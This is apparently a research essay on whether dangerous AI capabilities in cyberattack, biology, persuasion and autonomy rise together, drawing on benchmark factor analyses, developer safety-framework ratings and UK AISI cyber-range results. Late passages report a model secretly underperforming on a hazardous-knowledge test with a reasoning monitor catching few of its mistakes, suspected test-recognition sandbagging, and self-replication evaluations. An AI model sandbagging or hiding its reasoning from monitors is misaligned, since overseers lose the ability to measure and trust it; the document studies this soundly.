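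Defenders have AI too, and both Bostrom and Sotala measure danger relative to what the rest of the world can do. If defenders' systems improve as fast as attackers', the warning interval may never close in any domain. But an attacker can choose the weakest domain, so defenders have to succeed in all of them, and defences adapt faster in some domains than in others. A defender's AI might also share flaws with the attacker's if both came from the same developer.

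AIs could attack sooner if there are many of them. Sotala describes two systems that could each achieve a decisive advantage if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so both have reason to act while their chances are still poor. Such early attacks would be dangerous, but more of them would fail, which might give people more warning.

The remaining objection is that the first disaster might prevent the next one. A severe cyberattack could frighten governments into tightening control over biology and autonomous systems. This helps only if the first disaster is survivable and leaves governments able to act. Sotala worries about "global turbulence", in which a catastrophe weakens institutions and makes long-term planning harder, so that another AI project fails even worse.

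MIRI's researchers make the same point about a pandemic. Governments would be busy with the sick and the dead, while AI development might continue at nearly its previous speed. That would leave less time to control AI, even though the pandemic had given AI no new abilities. A cyberattack that shut down power stations and data centres, by contrast, might slow AI development. The first disaster may therefore lengthen or shorten the time left, depending on whether it does more harm to the AI industry or to governments.

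## Whether one general ability drives all the dangerous skills

AI models that do well on one test usually do well on others. How strongly this supports Yudkowsky and Soares against Musheno depends on how much of the difference between models a single number can capture, and on what that number measures.

Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether one general ability underlies different mental skills. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who scored well on one mental test tended to score well on the rest, and he proposed that a "general intelligence" was behind all of them. The AI equivalent is a general capability factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in models' scores across many tests.

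### How principal component analysis works

Researchers usually look for such a dimension with principal component analysis. It starts from a table with one row for each model and one column for each test. They normally rescale the columns so that every test has the same average and spread, because otherwise the test with the widest range of scores would dominate the result.

With only two tests, each model can be plotted as a dot on a graph, with one test score on each axis. The dots form a round cloud if the scores are unrelated, and a long, thin one if the same models do well on both tests. The long axis of the thin cloud is the first principal component. A model's position along it is a single score that replaces the original two with as little loss of information as possible. The second component runs at right angles to the first and captures the remaining variation. With twelve tests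 the graph would need twelve dimensions, but the procedure is the same.

The "share of variance" is the proportion of the total spread that lies along an axis. If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r* (where 0 means unrelated and 1 means a perfect match), then:

**first component's share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k**

When ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.7, the first principal component explains 73% of the variance in standardized scores. With two uncorrelated tests it still explains 50%, so a large share is weaker evidence of one general ability when it comes from only a few tests.

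Factor analysis is a similar method. It sets aside the variation unique to each test, then looks for dimensions that explain the variation the tests share. Some studies report percentages of this shared variation only, so their figures aren't strictly comparable with the others. Neither method can show what a dimension represents. A dimension that explains much of the variation might reflect one underlying ability, similar training data, or developers improving everything together.

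### One large dimension and several smaller ones

Early studies disagreed about how many dimensions language models' abilities have. Burnell and colleagues (2023) examined 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors. Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that the first component alone accounted for nearly 80% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed a much larger sample of 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor that accounted for about 66%. They preferred to call this factor achievement because it looked more like accumulated knowledge than an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

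Studies that include newer models also find one large dimension. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks (standard tests) into one number per model. The first component captures about half the variance, and all the main benchmarks have fairly similar weights in it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has also compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. A model's rank on a maths test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another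 maths test.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the total variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used twelve benchmarks, including four that imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. Among the 96 model configurations with complete scores (one model can appear at several effort settings), the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. The four work benchmarks didn't form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance.

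However, Zhu also hid each work benchmark in turn and tried to predict it from the other eleven. A single average score explained 77% of the variation in the hidden results, while three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small, and it reversed under a different family of prediction methods, but it suggests that a single score may leave out some information even when the standard test finds only one factor.

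Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the general factor has already begun to weaken. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It accounted for 80% among seven models from the next six months and 64% among four models from the period after that, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering.

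Four models are far too few to establish a decline. Even random scores would produce a large first component in a sample that small, and Krakauer accepts that he can't confirm a second factor from it. When he adds the models in order of release, the first component's share stays above 90%.

A model published online in September 2026 replaces the single index with four axes: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks that an AI system carries out step by step), and performance on older question-answering tests. The four-axis model predicted held-out scores much better than a one-dimensional version. Tests of hazardous biology and chemistry knowledge fell on the scientific axis, while software work fell mainly on the agentic one. If that division is real, it probably separates some biology skills from most cyberattack and autonomy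 skills.

But only 6% of the possible scores exist, an average of about six per test-taker. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different axes. The researchers therefore assumed that human experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that a new release in a model family probably improves on the last. The runs then produced consistent axes, but four of the ten still gave different positions for the human groups and some older or smaller models. These differences shifted the projected dates when AI would overtake various groups of people by anywhere from a few months to years.

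### How much of the correlation comes from time

Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so scores on different benchmarks can rise together even if the skills they measure are otherwise unrelated. Similarly, across a whole school, children with bigger feet know more words, because older children have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies. Within a single class, where children are about the same age, the relationship mostly disappears.

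Epoch AI warns that tests covering a long period will tend to rank models similarly. METR's time-horizon results, for example, run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 higher. Rankings can differ more between tests that cover only recent models.

Krakauer tried to correct for this by measuring how far each model stood above or below the trend for its release date. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. When Zhu made a similar adjustment, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The uncertainty range for that change runs from a rise of about 5 percentage points to a fall of about 33, so the true effect could be zero. Counting each underlying model only once gave a larger drop of 24 points.

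Model size has a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) compared results on 19 reasoning and language tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he controlled for the number of parameters in each model. In his standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, while in his preferred analysis three main factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns got almost the same three-way split without including size, just by putting the scores on a different mathematical scale, so the split doesn't show that model size had been hiding separate abilities.

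A sizeable general dimension remains after all of these adjustments. The adjustments may also remove too much, because some of what they take out is real progress from the better data and training methods used in newer models.

Whether to make the adjustment depends on how the correlation will be used. A government that wants to know whether hacking and biological ability will both be greater in two years can use the shared trend, whatever its cause, as long as the trend continues. But if a new model is surprisingly good at hacking, the government may want to know whether that model will also be surprisingly good at biology. To find out, the government needs to compare models released at about the same time, and the correlations are probably weaker among those models.

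### Tests of the dangerous skills themselves

Most of these studies use tests of mathematics, science and programming. Evidence on dangerous skills is thinner, and it varies by domain.

More capable models tend to know more dangerous facts. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) measured how safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. One benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, asks multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. It is scored as a measure of safety, so a model gets a better result by answering fewer questions correctly. These scores had a strong negative correlation with general capability, which means that more capable models generally answered more questions correctly. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and a multiple-choice test can't show whether somebody could use those facts in a laboratory.

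The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has made the clearest statement about cyberattack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, AISI regards this level of hacking skill as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. Other press accounts report the remark in more conditional terms.

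Two rival companies produced models with such similar abilities, which suggests that neither needed a secret technique to make its model good at hacking. But coding is very close to hacking, and a model that operates computers for hours without help has much of what a network attack requires. The remark is therefore good evidence that cyberattack and autonomy are linked, but much weaker evidence that either one brings skill in biology or persuasion.

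AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows model ability rising in chemistry and biology, in cyberattack and in autonomy. Models now do better than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, and they complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. Several separate abilities would also rise together if developers improved them over the same few years, so these results can't show whether one general ability drives the gains.

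Persuasion fits the idea of one general ability least well. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on the same fifteen models. In one test, the model argues for a deliberately wrong answer in a debate. In another, it plays a con artist trying to talk a second AI into donating money. All nine tests are automated, so the target is usually another AI or a scoring program, and the results may not carry over to people.

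The nine tests agreed only weakly on which models were most persuasive. The eight that gave reliable results had an average rank correlation of 0.25, and seven different models came first on at least one of the nine. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another. If two tests of persuasion can disagree that much, neither seems likely to predict danger in biology reliably.

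Refusals lowered the agreement between tests by about a quarter, because Dementaviciute and colleagues scored each refusal as zero and more capable models often refused the manipulative tasks. Most tests of honest argument tracked general capability, but two of the three manipulation tests didn't. General ability may therefore help a model argue well, while developers' safety training may hide how well it could manipulate.

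Willingness also varies between the other domains. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures whether models will use dangerous abilities, not how skilled they are. The correlation between general capability and safe behaviour was only about 0.10, and models were more willing to misbehave in cybersecurity and self-proliferation (spreading copies of themselves) than in other areas. A general factor for skill could therefore exist without one for dangerous behaviour. This counts against one part of Soares's prediction, that obedience will fail at about the time general ability arrives, although he was describing more capable systems than these.

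A more direct test would score many models from the same few months in all four domains, setting refusals aside, and measure how much of the variation in scores a single factor explains. Existing results cover only some of these combinations of model and domain, and a single factor explains the persuasion results least well.

### From index points to months

Even if a single general factor fully determined a model's skill in every domain, the dangers could arrive at different times, because they might require different levels of general ability. Models might be able to break into a poorly defended network long before they could guide a novice through growing a virus.

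Epoch's index lets us express this in months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores about 130 on it, and GPT-5, from 2025, scores about 150. The best score has been rising by roughly 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month, so two thresholds 5 points apart would be reached about four months apart. If the score rises steadily, the warning interval is the distance between the opening and closing thresholds divided by the yearly rise. The thresholds in this table are invented.

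| Invented domain | Opening threshold | Closing threshold | Warning interval | Closes after domain A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 170 | 16 months | n/a |
| B | 160 | 175 | 12 months | 4 months |
| C | 155 | 190 | 28 months | 16 months |

In this example, a single ability drives all three domains, but their warning intervals differ by more than a factor of two. Domain B has the shortest interval, although domain A's ends first.

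So even a perfect general capability factor isn't enough to show that dangers will arrive together. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also requires that the thresholds lie close together or that progress comes in jumps. Even small jumps could be enough, because if each new leading model scored 6 points above the last, one release could cross two thresholds that were 5 points apart. A perfect factor would still make the order in which the dangers arrive predictable, because you could work out a model's score in every domain from its score in one.

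Real factors predict scores less closely than that. If a factor accounts for 75% of the variance in a typical test, the unexplained part still has a standard deviation half as large as that of the scores themselves, because the standard deviation (the typical size of a difference) is the square root of the variance. If the models in a sample had a standard deviation of 12 index points (another invented figure), a model with a typical weakness in one domain would perform there as though it were about 7 points less capable overall. That gap equals five or six months of progress and is more than enough to reverse the order of two thresholds 5 points apart.

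The conversion also assumes that the index measures what determines a closing threshold. The index draws on standard benchmarks, but a closing threshold also depends on laboratories, defences and the public. A 5-point rise might make a large difference to hacking but barely change how many people believe a piece of propaganda.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one dimension captures so much of the variation in models' scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many abilities that must each be improved separately. Scores rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers fund work on all of those abilities.

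Benchmark scores would look much the same whether one general ability drives all the dangerous skills or the skills just happen to improve together, and past AI systems include examples that fit each possibility. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else, which fits the view that skills can improve separately. Early large language models fit the view that skills share a general ability, because training them to predict ordinary web text also made them better than specialised systems at many language tasks.

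Epoch's second component slightly supports the contingent explanation. It separates models that are good at computer tasks but weaker at vision and advanced maths from models with the opposite pattern. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this didn't also make its models outstanding at advanced maths. But the component is only borderline significant, and Epoch doesn't treat it as strong evidence.

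Epoch suggests telling the two possibilities apart by finding a test of something unusual that models haven't trained on, and checking whether scores on it still follow the general dimension. This is hard because outsiders rarely know what is in the training data. Haznitrama and colleagues come fairly close with three tests adapted from ones psychologists use to study human thinking. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of standard benchmarks. But the correlation was only 0.09 for one part, in which models complete a pattern of shapes in an image. Ten models are too few to settle the question, and trouble with images may explain much of the low correlation. Still, the two results show that a combined score can follow general ability closely while one skill within it does not.

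The two explanations differ on how long a danger can be delayed by limiting what a model is trained on. In a deep world, leaving virology out of the training would gain little time, because the model's general ability would make up for much of the gap. MIRI has a similar worry about an AI that learns only medicine. In a contingent world, the same omission could keep a model weak at biology for years, at least until someone else trained it on virology.

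If the dangerous skills rise together only because developers improve them all at once, the correlations between them are a less dependable guide to the future. They would last only while developers had the money, data and computing power to keep doing so. If a company cut back or specialised, the skills would improve at different rates, and the order in which dangers arrived would depend largely on which skills developers funded.

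## The order in which thresholds have been crossed since 2025

In 2025 developers began announcing that particular models had reached, or might have reached, the danger levels in their safety frameworks. The dates are a first test of Musheno's prediction that cyberattack would come first and laboratory work would hold biology back. It looks half right. At OpenAI, biology reached the lower level about seven months before cyberattack, but only cyberattack has reached the top level.

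### What the developers declared

In this table, "precaution" means that the company applied a level's safeguards because it couldn't rule the ability out, without having shown that the model had it.

| Date | Model | Declared level | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | ASL-3 protections, for weapons risks | Precaution |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
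| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | High in cyber | Precaution |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Critical in cyber | Judged met |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Below High in AI self-improvement | Judged not met |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | CB-1 | Judged met |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | CB-2; sustained doubling of research speed | Judged not met |
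| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Critical in cyber; High in biology and chemistry; High in AI self-improvement | Judged met |

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of safeguards, not a measure of ability. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's lower and upper thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

At OpenAI, cyberattack risk went from High to Critical in seven months, while biology had been at High for sixteen months by November 2026 without reaching Critical. Anyone in late 2025 who expected the first domain to reach High to also be the first to reach Critical would therefore have been wrong.

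The precautionary dates are also imprecise, because they record when a company could no longer rule an ability out, and the ability itself may have arrived later. The Critical rating for cyber also began as a precaution. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. It had rated all earlier models High or lower. A few weeks later, OpenAI concluded in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model, that Astra did meet the threshold. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that OpenAI has since given the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model.

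Self-improvement, which could speed up progress in every other field, moved fastest. Astra was below High on 3 September, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was at High by 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi singles out a very large jump on a test that asks a model to cut the time needed to train a small language model. The companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, stayed below High, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported.

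### The evidence for the Critical rating

A model reaches Critical in cyber if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems by itself, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

OpenAI tested Astra's skill at finding and exploiting flaws by giving it the source code of a widely used browser and of the core of an operating system. Human experts supervised for safety but weren't allowed to offer ideas. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Within 12 hours, it also found a way to gain higher privileges in the operating system.

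Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware with no planted flaws. According to its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. That is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires success against many hardened systems, unless the two companies mean different things by "hardened" or OpenAI's longer runs explain the discrepancy.

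Some of the standard tests are weaker evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspects that some of the answers were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but succeeded with a different one it recalled. OpenAI then built a version of the test using only flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

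### The cyber trend measured by AISI

The UK AI Security Institute doesn't sell models, so its measurements are a useful check on the companies' ratings. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how the institute measures its cyber trend. The institute uses a set of self-contained hacking tasks, such as working out what a program does without its source code. Experts have done over a third of them against the clock, and the institute relies on expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in expert time, that the model can complete 80% of the time, and fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

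In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first models that reason at length appeared. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't yet know whether they were a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

A revision of that size greatly changes the warning interval. Suppose, for illustration, that the opening and closing thresholds were six doublings apart. The interval would be 48 months at the first rate and about 28 at the second. A government that had planned around the November figure would have lost about 20 months of warning by February, even though no new attack had taken place.

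The 4.7-month figure is fairly robust for the models it covers. Leaving out any one model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's data on software tasks imply a similar figure of 4.2 months. The newest models are much harder to measure, because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This limit keeps old and new models comparable but understates what the new ones can do. Without it, the new models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

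### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI also tests models on whole attacks in cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The network is small and has no active defenders, and the attacker starts with a foothold inside it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

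The institute meant its next range, Zero Energy, to remain unsolved for much longer. It spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy simulates a research company's network, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and a separate workstation for administrators. Its builders planted no weakness for models to find. Without any hints, models had to recover a scrambled form of the password for the research network's main administrator account.

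In the results announced in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

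Several features of the test made the attack easier than a real one would be:

- The models ran with their safeguards off.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation.
- A router error let the models reach internal servers directly, although they still had no login details.

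The router error weakens any claim about what Astra could do to a real network from outside. It weakens the comparison between models much less, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably started with the same advantage and still failed. However, better tools or a larger budget might have improved the results, and Engadget quotes the institute as believing the models can probably do more than they showed.

The Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare reports in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* that the institute considers the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. But he also warns, according to Help Net Security, that the test doesn't show that a model could evade a capable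 security team. None of these ranges measures that ability, which matters most for the closing threshold.

### Biology and self-replication at AISI

AISI's measurements partly support the order in which developers declared the lower levels. The institute wrote two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry, about topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best score was about 60% above theirs. In cyber, the first model to complete tasks that usually need ten years of experience appeared only in 2025.

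However, the biology questions test knowledge, while the cyber tasks require a model to carry out the work. Models looked less advanced when AISI asked them to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA that researchers use in genetic engineering. They could find the right DNA sequences in online databases, but they struggled to complete a design and sometimes joined the pieces in the wrong order. Biology's early lead may therefore have been in answering questions, and trials in which people do the laboratory work have had less clear results.

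For autonomy, the most relevant results are on self-replication, where success on AISI's simplified tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI then had no evidence of a model trying to replicate without being told to. The results don't show whether or when a threshold was crossed, because nobody has established what success rate would make a model hard to contain.

OpenAI's Critical level for cyber also requires a model to work without human intervention, so Astra's rating is partly a finding about autonomy. Part of the improvement was in long unsupervised work, although the table shows a change only in cyber.

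### Whether abilities or definitions set the order

OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" thresholds do not necessarily mark the same amount of danger in biology as in cyber. If OpenAI had set these thresholds differently, models might have crossed them in a different order.

The definitions differ between domains. A model reaches High in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, which it might do mostly through good advice. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. The latter would presumably require automated laboratories as well as a capable model. Reaching Critical in cyber requires only computers, so biology's Critical level may be farther away than cyber's.

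Whether a model passes OpenAI's tests for High in biology also depends on where OpenAI sets the pass marks and how it counts answers. Astra passed three of the four tests. On virology troubleshooting, it scored 56%, well above the 31% that OpenAI estimates a strong expert would score. It failed the test on fixing errors in published laboratory procedures, scoring 41% against a pass mark of 54%. On practical knowledge that rarely appears in print, it scored 63% against a pass mark of 80%, but it passed because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%. That rule is sensible for safety, since a refusal can hide knowledge.

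The thresholds for Critical in biology are even less settled. OpenAI says that most of them were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. In one test, models predict how well altered virus shells will assemble around their contents. Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, below the threshold of 0.600. If the threshold had been 0.52, both models would have crossed it, and on that test biology would have reached its top level before cyber did. However, OpenAI judges by four tests together, and Astra fell far short of the thresholds on the other three.

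Comparing the same two models on cyber and biology tests avoids the question of where to set the thresholds. Most of these scores come from OpenAI, but some of the cyber results come from Irregular, and the last three biology results come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

| Test | Field | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and hardware | Cyber | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
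| Attacks with many stages, average success | Cyber | 27% | 59% |
| Analysing programs without source code, best of four tries | Cyber | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking software like that used to contain AI agents | Cyber | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Predicting assembly of virus shells | Biology | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Predicting effects of changes to a human protein | Biology | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Predicting which coronaviruses enter which cells | Biology | 0.43 | 0.45 |
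| Knowledge of human pathogens | Biology | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| Evading DNA-order screening | Biology | 0.726 | 0.728 |
| Rebuilding published biological AI models | Biology | 69% | 83% |

The cyber scores rose sharply between the two models, while most of the biology scores hardly changed. One of the larger biology gains was in rebuilding published AI models, which is mainly software work on a biological subject. These results fit Musheno's view better than the view that one ability drives every danger. They also fit the four-axis model, which puts hazardous biology knowledge and long computer tasks on different axes.

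The scales differ, so a gain of 0.10 in predicting protein changes may be harder to achieve than a gain of 30 points on a hacking test. The prediction tests also have an unknown ceiling, because laboratory measurements contain errors that no model could predict. Still, differences in scale would be unlikely to produce this pattern if hacking and biology had improved equally. Cyber's lead in 2026 is therefore better supported than biology's lead in 2025, which is based mainly on two precautionary ratings for different kinds of danger.

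Models could also be hiding some of their biological ability. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge and to conceal that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that Astra can secretly underperform when told to, but does not show that it does so on its own.

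OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed little overall change from the previous Astra, but Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised OpenAI's tests and held back. However, the two evaluators used different tests, which could explain the disagreement instead. If thezvi is right, biology is closer to Critical than its rating suggests, and the gap between the two fields is smaller.

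Comparing companies is harder still, because they track different things. Anthropic has no equivalent of OpenAI's cyber levels, so its record couldn't show cyber thresholds being crossed before those in other domains, even though its model was the first to finish The Last Ones. Google's alert thresholds are designed to trigger early, so comparing them with OpenAI's High ratings would make Google's models look dangerous sooner than they were.

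OpenAI's record of crossed thresholds does not include persuasion, which the company stopped tracking in 2025. The table of contents of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists only biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as tracked categories. A model could therefore become far more persuasive than any human without crossing any threshold OpenAI has declared.

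## Where harm starts at a sharp line and where it grows by degrees

The length of a warning interval depends partly on how harm grows as AI systems become more capable. If harm grows gradually, a slightly better model causes slightly more damage, so people see small disasters before large ones. If harm starts at a sharp line, a model just below it causes no damage, and the first incident could be one that nobody can contain. Yudkowsky and Soares's chain reaction has a sharp line, while Musheno's obstacles could produce either pattern.

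### How steady progress produces a sudden rise

Harm can start suddenly even if ability improves steadily. Suppose an attack has 32 stages that must all succeed, and a model has the same independent chance of success at each one. Then:

**chance of completing the attack = (reliability per stage)³²**

The chance of completing all 32 stages is 3% at 90% reliability per stage, 52% at 98% and 72% at 99%. In the next table, progress is steady because the failure rate per stage halves each time. The figures are invented, except for the 32 stages, which match the number of steps in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

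| Failure rate per stage | Success at one stage | Success at all 32 stages |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 90% | 3% |
| 5% | 95% | 19% |
| 2.5% | 97.5% | 44% |
| 1.25% | 98.75% | 67% |

If each halving took four months, the chance of a complete attack would go from almost nothing to 44% in a year. A government that counted only completed attacks would have very little notice, while one that tested the stages separately would have seen the failure rate falling all year. The length of the warning therefore depends on what the government measures. Something similar happened on The Last Ones, where the best average rose from 16 steps to 22 between February and April 2026, while complete attacks went from none in ten attempts to six in ten, according to figures that Anterola, Ball and colleagues collected in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026).

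In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a similar model fitted METR's results on software and research tasks. In this model, an AI system has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success, so a system that succeeds at half of one-day tasks succeeds at a quarter of two-day tasks.

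On this model, the tasks a system can complete 99% of the time are about one-seventieth as long as those it can complete half the time. Going from 50% to 99% on a task of fixed length would take about four years if the length of task a system can complete doubles every seven months, the rate Ord used, and about two years if it doubles every four months. The length of the warning therefore depends on how much reliability an attacker needs. A spy agency that has to avoid being caught may wait for 99%, which gives defenders years of warning after models reach 50%. A criminal gang that loses little by failing may start much earlier.

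Ord later changed his mind and concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that time-horizon curves can't show this. If a model has 99% reliability per stage on half its tasks and 80% on the rest, nearly all the attempts that survive 32 stages will be on the easier tasks. Failures will then seem to become rarer as attempts continue, even though the failure rate on each task never changes. An average over many tasks can therefore look gradual even when success at any particular task rises sharply.

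Zhao looked for the difference by comparing repeated runs of the same tasks in METR's data. For five leading models in an older release of the data, the results were evidence against a falling failure rate, but they rely on assumptions that can't be checked with the data. In a newer release, the answer depends on how METR obtained its human completion times.

### Retries, partial success and human help

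A model that can retry failed stages doesn't need to be nearly perfect. If it passes 90% of stages on the first try and can retry each failed stage once, it passes 99% of them, which raises its chance of completing all 32 from 3% to 72%. Retries make harm start to rise at a lower level of ability, but they don't make the rise more gradual.

Attempts by many different attackers are more useful as a warning. If a thousand gangs each made one attempt with a 3% chance of success, about 30 would succeed, so defenders would see damage while the model was still too unreliable for most attackers to count on.

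Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which repeated runs of a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. A model that lacks a necessary skill will usually fail however often it tries. A failed attempt may also alert the target, which can then block the next one.

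Recovering from mistakes helps too. In the data Ord used, people succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded at about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. This may be because they were better than AI systems at correcting earlier errors, although Ord notes that mixing people of different abilities could produce the same pattern.

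Partial success also makes the harm grow by degrees, because an intruder who never reaches the main database may still steal passwords or shut down a few computers. AISI's test, The Last Ones, can record this kind of progress because its 32 steps fall into nine milestones that evaluators can score separately (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

Finally, a person can take over the stages that a model does badly. If an expert reliably handled 16 of the 32 stages and the model handled the others at 90%, the chance of success would be 19%, compared with 3% for the model alone. Skilled attackers should therefore benefit first, then less skilled ones, and eventually models acting alone. This order gives defenders some warning, as long as the first group can't already do damage that can't be contained.

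### Ladders and gates

In Musheno's CSIS paper, a "gate" is the point beyond which a particular harm becomes feasible for a given attacker. Each attacker already has some of what it needs to get there. A group that has expertise and money but no materials cannot reach its gate, however good its plans are.

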